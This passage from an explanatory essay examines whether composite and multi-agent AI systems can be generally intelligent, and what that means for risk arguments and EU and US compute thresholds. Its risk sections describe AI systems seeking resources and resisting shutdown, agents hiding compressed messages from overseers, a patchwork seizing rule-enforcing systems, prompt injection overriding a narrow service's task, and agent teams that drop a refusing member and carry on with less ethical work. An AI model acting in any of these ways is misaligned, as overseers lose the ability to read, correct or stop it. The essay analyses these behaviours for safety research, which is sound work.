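More important for composite systems, every worker in these teams was a general language model. The study shows when dividing work among general agents is worthwhile. It can't show whether narrow components together form a general system, though a system built from them would face the same overhead in passing work between components.

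### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of agent teams at work and sorts them into three groups. Kim and colleagues note that the people who classified the failures agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Poor design of the system | An agent ignores its role, repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop |
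| Poor communication between agents | An agent withholds a fact that another needs, or ignores what another has told it |
| Poor checking | The team stops too early, or approves work after a superficial test |

Design faults were the largest group, at just over 40% of failures, and checking faults were the smallest. In one case, a team wrote a chess program and approved it because the code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess. The agents could write code and knew the rules, but the team had no step that applied those rules to the code.

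Adding agents makes communication harder. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because each person then has more colleagues to talk to. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 16 people form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of agents that develop applications, and found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent.

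That doesn't make eight the cheapest size. Suppose a job takes a fixed amount of work W, and coordinating n agents costs cn². The cost per agent is then

W/n + cn

which is lowest when n = √(W/c). If W is 64c, the minimum is at eight agents, but the total cost there is 128c, compared with 65c for one agent. Under these assumptions the team of eight costs almost twice as much as one agent, so it's worth using only if it works faster or better.

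### A small model in charge

The orchestrator can be less capable than other parts of the system. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to decide which tools and other models to call. The training rewarded it for answering correctly, keeping costs low and following the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, the system scored 37.1%. GPT-5 scored 35.1% and cost about two and a half times as much to run.

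The training mattered, because a small model that was merely instructed to coordinate the same tools sent most of its calls to GPT-5. A model seems able to learn when to call a tool and which one to call without also acquiring all of the tools' knowledge.

But the composite's components included GPT-5 itself, alongside specialised models for mathematics and code, and it beat GPT-5 partly by calling it at the right moments. This is good evidence that a weak orchestrator with strong parts can outperform a strong model working alone, but it doesn't show what a system made only of narrow parts can do.

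### Thirty points on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with hidden rules and goals. It used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% in the standard harness. Faisal reports an even wider gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with its provider's settings and 49.8% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, so which company appears to be ahead depends on the harness.

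Under its testing policy, ARC Prize turns off tools such as code execution in both harnesses unless the published settings enable them, and it keeps web search off because it could leak the private games. Each score comes from one run, so a difference of a point or two means little. In its account of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize says it expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness.

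The 30 points belong mostly to the model, and measure how much worse it plays when it has to rely on written notes. The adapted harness only preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. It contains no game rules, tools or second model, and couldn't play at all by itself. The human players in ARC Prize's tests could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. One could object that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence too, and that the standard harness rightly tests it.

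The size of the gap also depends on the model's reasoning effort, not just on the harness. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort.

Other harnesses add more than memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, has played the 25 public games in three set-ups with the same weights.

| Set-up | Score | What the model has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% | Recent moves and its short notes |
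| OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | Its earlier reasoning, and a summary of what no longer fits |
| Schema | 95.35% | A procedure for working out how a game functions |

The middle result is from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The last is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. When a game's score was below 80, the researchers ran it again at higher effort and kept the better score, which raises the total somewhat.

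Schema's procedure isn't specific to one game, but people designed it for games of this kind, so Chollet would attribute part of the resulting skill to its designers. GPT-6 Astra does something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that the model's notes used a compact algebraic shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. A newer model can have, without a harness, an ability that earlier models got from one.

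At the other extreme, one public harness scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying the moves of human players, so it would do just as well without a model. Harnesses can also be narrower than their designers intended. Researchers who had seen only three of the public games built harnesses and then tested them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

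### Swapping, removing and surprising

These cases suggest how to find out where a composite's generality lies. An examiner can make three changes and watch what happens to the scores:

1. Replace the orchestrator with a weaker one and keep the specialists.
2. Remove a specialist and keep everything else.
3. Set a task that no component was built for, and give it to the whole system and to each part alone.

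A weaker router would send more of the imaginary assistant's requests to the wrong specialist, so a drop in all three subjects wouldn't by itself prove that the original router had been solving the problems. The examiner also needs to test the original router without its specialists. If it can still play reasonable chess and do most of the arithmetic, much of the assistant's breadth came from the router.

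Without Stockfish, the assistant could not play chess, but its arithmetic would be unchanged. A system with a capable orchestrator might instead write a simple chess program or reason about the position itself. It could still play, though less well.

The most important test is an unfamiliar task. If the whole system succeeds but the orchestrator does equally well alone, the specialists added nothing. The ability comes from the combination if the whole system succeeds and every part fails on its own. Patchwork AGI, in which a group of agents is general although none of its members is, would require many such successes across many kinds of task.

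Existing studies cover parts of this test. *ToolOrchestra* swapped the orchestrator while keeping the same helpers, and found that training the orchestrator improved the results. On ARC-AGI-3's private games, with all runs at maximum effort, the model matters more than the harness. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness lowers the score by 55 points, while keeping Astra and removing the adapted harness lowers it by 36.

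Schema's score, by contrast, changed little between models. It scored 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that one of those Claude models, Opus 4.8, scored only 1.5% on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. The improvement may not be due almost entirely to the harness, because all three models can write and debug programs, which Schema requires. A more informative test would use a model that can barely program. If the score collapsed, that would show that Schema depends on a broad ability the three tested models share.

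Removing parts can also show that they were never useful. One of three winning entries that ARC Prize (2026) describes from an early stage of its 2026 contest added a lot of extra machinery to an open-weight model, but its best run had all of that machinery switched off. The entrant also found that scores on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores, so an engineer who tested only on those games might have kept the machinery and believed that it helped.

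None of these studies makes all three changes to a system without a broad language model. AlexNot is the closest to a composite of purely narrow parts. Case and Danger gave it simple pattern-matchers, which guide a search for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. It solves about one unfamiliar puzzle in eight, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. So narrow parts and a search procedure can produce some ability that nobody programmed directly. It is hard to judge how much, because Case and Danger chose the pattern-matchers for this kind of puzzle and had to build a separate version, AlexNot-ODE, to find equations in scientific data.

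Even a perfect score on unfamiliar games would show only that a system can handle one kind of novelty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. It can discover a game's hidden goal by experimenting, but it has much less chance to experiment when a person makes a vague request. An orchestrator that misreads the request will send the wrong work to every specialist.

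### Collective intelligence in human groups

Human groups are composites too, and psychologists have asked whether they have a general ability of their own. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five on varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of two studies, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the next factor for only 18%. The researchers called the first factor c, by analogy with g, the general intelligence factor in individuals.

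Each of those 40 groups then played draughts against a computer. A group's c predicted its result fairly well (r = 0.52), but its members' average intelligence did not (r = 0.18, which could easily be chance in so small a sample). Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups had a higher c when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a lower c when a few people did most of the talking.

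Two papers in 2017 disputed this apparently strong evidence that general ability can come from the way parts work together. Credé and Howardson reanalysed published data and found that a single factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also showed that much the same correlations could arise if some groups made little effort on any task. In three new studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups and that taking turns had no benefit.

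The largest analysis supports the original finding. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, c, and how a group worked together predicted c better than its members' skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, and much of the data came from the same circle of researchers, so the dispute isn't fully settled. But 1,356 groups are much better evidence than 40, and it now seems likely that c exists and that individual ability contributes more to it than the 2010 paper suggested.

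The collective intelligence factor, c, offers less support for composite AI systems than it may seem to. Every group member was already generally intelligent, so c measures how well general parts combine. It also describes only differences between groups, as g does between individuals, so it doesn't explain why any group can discuss both ethics and draughts.

The connections between members still matter, even when the members stay the same. Kim and colleagues used the same models in every kind of team. The independent teams, whose agents never exchanged messages, came last on at least four of the six kinds of work but first on the command-line tasks.

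## How does the definition change the arguments about AI risk?

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe start from a single, generally intelligent system. In a typical version, someone gives the system an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Money, computers and staying switched on would help with almost any such goal, so the system has a reason to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the system also has the skills to get them and can improve itself faster than people can react, nobody may be able to stop it.

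This argument relies on generality in three places, and a composite system might satisfy one premise without the others.

| Premise | Why the argument needs it | Can a composite satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills broad enough to gain power | The system has to earn money, persuade people and break into computers | Yes, if something can combine its specialists |
| One goal pursued across many domains | Separate skills threaten people more if something directs them to the same end | A switchboard can't; an orchestrator or a team might |
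| Self-improvement | People lose the time they would need to correct mistakes | Yes, if some components do AI research |

The imaginary assistant with a thousand extra programs may count as general if generality means breadth, but it has no goal that extends across its programs. Stockfish, for example, searches for moves that win the current chess game, and money wouldn't help it find them. The assistant therefore has no reason to seek power, although a person could use it to seek power.

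In the discussion below his essay *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) says the main arguments for danger depend on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and the ability to self-improve, so a system with less of these should be safer. Wei Dai disagrees, because he believes that AI could go wrong in many independent ways and that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe, including those that are not very agent-like. Ngo replies that few people have examined those other arguments closely. The paperclip argument doesn't apply to a composite without a unified goal, but that isn't enough to show that the composite is safe.

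### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a general agent. He calls this alternative comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating text, and the whole becomes general because some services develop new ones. If someone requests a task that no service does, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. This is a much larger version of a composite that trains new specialists on demand.

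Drexler expects AI research to speed itself up in a similar way:

1. Advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI therefore automate more and more of AI research, which leads to further advances.

One service could search for better training methods while another tested them, and people could use the results to improve both. None of these steps requires a program that rewrites itself. Drexler thus rejects the self-improving agent but still allows for rapid improvement, which could leave people just as little time to react. He responds that basic research can safely run fast with little human guidance because it only produces building blocks, while people keep control of how to apply them.

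Drexler expects less danger mainly because the tasks have limits. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job ends when it returns the translated text. Training it to be accurate and cheap to run would discourage it from putting effort into anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People often use it to warn that a very intelligent AI could have terrible goals. Drexler points out that such an AI could equally have small, short-term goals, which give it no reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

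Separating development from use also helps. If a service stops learning before release, customers get the version its developers tested. People can also have one service propose a plan and others look for flaws in it.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares such a system to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understands everything. Competing AI planners would propose options, people would choose among them with advice from AI systems that critique the options, and specialised systems would carry out tasks within fixed budgets. He argues that opposing roles, different training and limited communication would make it hard for the components to collude. He accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but he doesn't think high capability requires such a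 goal.

The weak point is that people have to keep choosing limited tasks. "Run this company and increase its profits" is a service many customers would buy, and it has no natural end. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and help people who intend harm. He also called for more research on preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic critique, his recent work still leaves open when people might want agents anyway.

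### Integrated agents and general components

Companies might choose a single agent over a set of services because it works better. Ngo suggests in *AGIs as collectives* that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain fit together efficiently. Training all of an AI's parts together might give it a similar advantage. But it is easier to change how members of a group cooperate than to change the design of a brain, and teams of agents already beat single agents at some kinds of work. If integration helps most with open-ended jobs like running a company, Drexler's safer set of services will be least competitive at the jobs that matter most.

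Matthew Barnett raises a different problem in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He took Drexler's report to suggest that developers would train a separate model for each task. Instead, they now train a large foundation model on general data and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. In Barnett's made-up example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. Automating 1,000 tasks would then cost $1,000 trillion with separate models but only about $2 trillion with a foundation model, so automation could spread very quickly once someone had built the foundation model.

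Foundation models also change what it means for a component to be narrow. A translation service adapted from one has a narrow job, but it may still be able to write code or explain chemistry. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument about limited tasks, because he always expected services to have broad knowledge, but it does make the limits easier to break. If hidden instructions in a document override the translator's task, it may have the skills to carry them out, whereas a failure in Stockfish can only produce bad chess moves.

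Components built from the same foundation model may also share its faults. Barnett notes that a problem in one such model could spread throughout the economy, though he thinks that having only a few developers might make the models easier to control. Shared faults would weaken Drexler's system of critics, because a critic built from the same model as the planner might miss the same errors.

In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett and a reader disagreed partly about what makes many systems one agent. The reader argued that the copies of ChatGPT were closer to a single entity than to an economy of services, because they had the same memories, largely the same values, and no factions. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a limited service, and that its copies didn't plan together to achieve long-term goals.

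### When a group acts as one agent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many very general domains. He defines it by the performance of the whole and doesn't require each member to be general, so a system of narrow parts could qualify in principle.

Ngo took the word "collective" from Bostrom but uses it for groups whose members are each generally intelligent. The members might all be copies of one model, and they can swap roles, which Drexler's specialised services can't do. Ngo compares such a group to humanity as seen by chimpanzees. Millions of people with a shared culture were intelligent enough to take over the world, though no single person was.

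Ngo thinks a collective would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AI, because its members might have different goals. But competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Companies competing for timber can destroy a forest where chimpanzees live, even if none of them wants to harm chimpanzees. A collective could also be harder to retrain than a single AI, because it may be unclear which member's behaviour needs to change when a joint project fails.

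*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if people can successfully predict its behaviour, including its response to new conditions, by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal. This test excludes trivial cases such as a rock, which behaves just like an agent that doesn't care about anything, because describing the rock that way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

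Their simplest example pairs an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. The pair behaves as if it were trying to maximise the real reward, so two parts with limited jobs can form a system with a goal that neither part has. Engineers designed such pairs to maximise reward, however, so the example doesn't show that this is likely to happen by accident.

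Examiners could apply the same idea to a composite system. Suppose a team of agents ships parcels and a flood closes its usual road. If the agent that books lorries switches to trains and the agent that schedules staff moves people to the station, an examiner could have predicted both changes by treating the team as one agent whose goal is to deliver parcels. If each agent carries on with its old job, treating the team as one agent doesn't help predict what it does.

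### Patchwork AGI

A network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that a group of agents could reach this level before any single agent does.

Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

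The example shows that a group can do a job that its members can't, but it's a weak example of a new kind of intelligence. Each agent is limited mostly by missing tools, and a single language model with search, a document reader and a code runner could attempt the whole report. Someone has also decided in advance what steps a financial report needs. A stronger example would be a group that worked out for itself how to do a job that nobody had divided up before.

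The economic argument is better. The most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and need routers to choose among them. Suppose a job costs $1 with a leading model and 5 cents with a specialist. If finding and connecting the specialist costs another $2, businesses will use the leading model. If a standard protocol for communication between agents cuts that $2 to 10 cents, the specialist costs 15 cents in total, and the network grows. Tomašev and colleagues expect the risk to arrive sooner if these costs fall. It could also arrive suddenly, because a better orchestrator could use skills already in the network.

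But a single model could still become general first, even if specialists are cheap. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The leading models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes a patchwork less likely to be the first AGI, though networks of general models could still have abilities that no single model has.

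Tomašev and colleagues would call a network of agents patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as photographing a building or giving an expert opinion. They admit that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a group with a person in it can easily be general. They therefore consider who sets the goals and coordinates the work, which excludes Mechanical Turk, where people do both. But it is hard to hire people for a narrow job without also getting their general abilities. Someone sent to photograph a building may notice that it is on fire and call for help, which the network's instructions might not have covered.

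A patchwork might have no clear starting date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for three signs:

- The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a faster rate.
- Some agents form a stable, closely connected group, which the researchers call an "intelligence core".

Monitoring is necessary because nobody could test every group of agents in advance. A market of 1,000 agents contains more than 8 trillion possible groups of five. But the third sign, close connections between agents, would produce many false alarms. Agents that process a company's payroll, for example, would exchange a lot of data every month and might never do anything else. Close connections are more worrying when the group also solves problems it couldn't solve before, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend looking for the two together.

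Their proposed safeguards have four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful group behaviour difficult or expensive | Controlled access to the outside world, taxes on harmful side effects, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious prompts |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect what the rules didn't prevent | Tracking connections between agents, independent human overseers |
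| Regulation | Enforce responsibility from outside | Legal liability, insurance, international standards |

If each layer missed one danger in ten, independently of the others, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But the layers may not be independent if the agents and their AI overseers share a foundation model. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a powerful person or company, or the patchwork itself, could take over the central systems that enforce the rules.

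Like Drexler, they see a possible advantage in having many agents, since people can regulate messages and payments between agents more easily than they can inspect a single network's reasoning. Ngo suggests limiting how much data agents can exchange, to make a collective easier to understand. Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, objects that agents would compress their messages to fit the limit, and that well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decode it.

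### Is it enough to make each agent safe?

Tomašev and colleagues claim that most safety methods, such as training a model on human feedback and monitoring its reasoning, assume a single AI. These methods could miss a danger that appears only when agents work together.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for such a danger by giving the same twelve tasks to one model and to a team made from that model. In ten, the AI acted as a consultancy advising a business. The researchers based these on cases in which US regulators accused companies of breaking the law, such as a lender accused of raising its profits through discrimination. In the other two, the AI wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. AI graders scored the consultancy's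 proposals for business value and for how well they followed principles from Claude's published constitution.

The teams' work was better for business but less ethical. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the team's on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because the single agent refused more tasks and got full marks for refusing, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. On a task about increasing painkiller sales, for example, the single agent scored 5.16 and the team 3.42. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found a gap.

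One cause was that when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses 60% of tasks, and the team stops only if all five refuse. The team would then refuse only about 8% of tasks. In practice, the difference between a single agent's refusal rate and the team's would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to refuse the same things.

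Dividing the work was another cause, because agents that worked on a small part of a problem overlooked ethical limits on the whole problem. This complicates Drexler's case for limited tasks. A narrow task gives an agent less opportunity to pursue its own goals, but it can also keep the agent from seeing a reason to refuse. For example, an agent asked only to make an advertisement more persuasive may not know that the product is addictive.

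Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows this gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no study of this kind has shown that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. Teamwork may therefore have exposed faults the model already had. This makes little practical difference to a developer, because tests of the single agent would still have made the team look safer than it was.

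So Tomašev and colleagues are right that making each agent safe isn't enough. But existing tests can still be useful, because Shen and colleagues found the problem by grading the team's finished work the same way as the single agent's. A company can test any composite it controls this way, but testing is much harder when the agents belong to hundreds of companies and no one has access to them all. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the worst case, in which every agent passes its own audit while the network has general abilities that no audit measures. *Institutional AI* (2026) responds to *Distributional AGI Safety* with a governance framework for the whole system.

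### Dangers that don't require general intelligence

A system could also be very dangerous without being general. Hendrycks and colleagues list seven strategically important types of AI and note that some could arrive before AGI.

| Type | What it can do | Does the definition require breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | No |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | No |
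| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself | Not explicitly |
| AGI | Match the range and skill of a well-educated adult | Yes |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research without people and produce much better AI | Only within AI research |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in almost every domain | Yes |
| Replacement AI | Do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work | Yes |

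Suppose a composite system has four programs. One maps a power company's computer network, another finds flaws in its software, a third writes code to exploit those flaws, and the fourth plans the attack and passes results between the others. Together they can shut down a power grid, but they can't follow a film, recognise a face or remember yesterday's conversation.

| Standard | Verdict on the four-program system |
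|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Far below 100%, so not AGI |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Narrow, because its set of tasks is clearly scoped |
| Chollet's measure | Little credit for skills that engineers built in |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Over the line |

The first three verdicts might reassure someone worried about a system that pursues its own goals in every area of life, but someone responsible for the power grid should care only about the last verdict.

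A system could also score 100% on the AGI scale without being a pandemic AI, since most well-educated adults can't engineer a pathogen. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* notes that AI has not yet reached Morris and colleagues' "competent" level of AGI, although current systems perform at expert level on coding tasks that take several hours. An examiner who waited for competent AGI before testing for hacking skills could be too late.

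Using specific dangers as the trigger still leaves open what to judge, because each definition on the list describes "an AI", which could mean one program or many. Drexler's research services could together count as recursive AI if they needed no human input, even though none of them improves itself. In the attack on the power grid, none of the four programs could do the job alone, so an examiner who tested them one at a time would find each one below the threshold.

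## How does the definition change legal and policy thresholds?

The main laws on advanced AI don't use the term AGI. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, while California and New York regulate models trained with a very large amount of computation. All three laws mostly apply to models individually, so a firm that combines several models may avoid duties it would have if it trained one model with the same abilities.

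### A general system needs a general part

The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system can serve a variety of purposes and must be "based on a general-purpose AI model".

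The imaginary assistant contains no such model if its router is simple. It could serve a thousand more purposes with a thousand more narrow programs and still not be a general-purpose AI system in law. Replacing the router with a large language model would probably make it one. This rule suits the composites of 2026, since most of the broad ones contain a language model. But "based on" is vague, and lawyers could argue either way about a system whose language model only turned finished answers into polite sentences.

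The assistant would still be an AI system, and many of the Act's duties depend on how people use a system. A program that screens job applicants can be high-risk however narrow it is. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) objects that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. It compares this to letting a general practitioner operate on an eye more freely than an ophthalmologist can. The comparison is only partly fair, because developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have duties that nobody else has.

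El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that the number of purposes a system has depends on how someone describes them. If a language model translates messages on a social media platform, its purpose could be described as social media, translation or predicting the next piece of text. They prefer to count the tasks outside users can ask a system to perform. By that count, the assistant with a thousand extra programs would be very general, which is the opposite of its status under the Act.

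The Act doesn't set a test for "significant generality", so the Commission proposed one in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For many language models, developers can estimate the total as

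C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it above the line. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens. That gives 7.5 × 10²², so it falls below the line despite having six times as many parameters.

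According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

A model's breadth can override the computation threshold in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't general-purpose if it can only play chess or only transcribe speech, even though transcription generates text. A model trained with less computation can still qualify if it does a wide range of tasks well. The European Commission therefore uses computation as an easy first test of breadth. It doesn't require a model to learn new tasks after release. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

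### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it once a general-purpose model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model isn't that capable. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattacks and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

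The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold. The Act's criteria include how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. A model's breadth and its ability to learn can therefore both affect the decision.

The required level of capability rises as the best models improve. A model that matched the best models in 2025 might no longer qualify in 2027, although it would be no less dangerous.

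The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments changed the timetable for high-risk systems but left the rules on general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The most important change for composites is that the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. If a firm builds a composite from other companies' models, the Commission supervises those models, but a national authority will usually supervise the composite itself.

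### Ten specialists joined by one firm

Suppose a firm buys ten specialist models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but together they took 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold.

If the specialists are as narrow as a chess program, their total training compute makes no difference, because the presumption of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models. Even a single chess model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be exempt. If the ten are instead language models that specialise in subjects such as law or medicine but can still do many other things, each is probably a general-purpose model, and its developer has to document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Any further legal consequences depend on how the firm joins the models.

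| How the firm joins the models | Operations that count | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| A router sends each request to one of ten separate models | Probably 3 × 10²⁴ for each model | No |
| The firm averages their weights to make one model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The firm builds them into one network with a learned router | Probably 3 × 10²⁵, plus the new training | Yes |
| The firm trains a new model on their answers | The new training, plus the work of generating any private training data | Only if the new work is that large |

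A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The European Commission tells developers who merge existing weights, or build them into a new model, to count the computation that produced those weights. It doesn't require this for distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an older one. If the firm spent 10²⁴ operations generating private training data with the specialists and 2 × 10²⁴ training a new model on it, the total would be 3 × 10²⁴. That is a tenth of the computation used to train the specialists, even though the new model might have learned much of what they learned.

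The guidelines don't mention routing between separate models. One argument for adding up the computation across the models is that developers must normally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Customers who send every request to the same address, under one brand name, might also reasonably think they were using one model. The argument against is that this rule covers computation for a single model, and the Act treats whatever connects a model to its users as part of a system.

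If a firm puts ten separate networks behind a router, and each is below the legal threshold for training compute, the more natural reading is that the system contains ten models and none crosses the threshold. The firm probably doesn't have to add their training compute together. But another product with the same abilities could carry different legal duties if it were a mixture of experts with ten sub-networks, because that is one model and its developer has to count all of the training compute.

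Merging the weights also makes it unclear who has to notify the Commission. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Here that threshold would be 10²⁴ operations, and averaging ten sets of weights takes far fewer. If training the other nine models counts as part of the modification, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations and the firm is clearly the provider. If only the new calculations count, the firm is not the provider, and it is unclear whether anyone has to report the merged model, since none of the ten original developers made it.

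Designation might fill some of these gaps. Suppose the firm coordinates the ten specialists with a language model of 8 billion parameters, the size of the orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra*, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the coordinating model is probably a general-purpose model. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation, and the ten specialists would be this model's tools. It also says that AI agents aren't a separate legal category and that its views on them are preliminary. Designation still wouldn't cover a composite made entirely of narrow models, because it would contain no general-purpose model to designate.

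### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

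The ten specialists would be exempt even if California added up their training operations, because the total, 3 × 10²⁵, is less than a third of the limit. The total for 34 specialists would be just over the limit, but the law counts each model's operations separately, and a firm that only connects finished models hasn't trained a frontier model.

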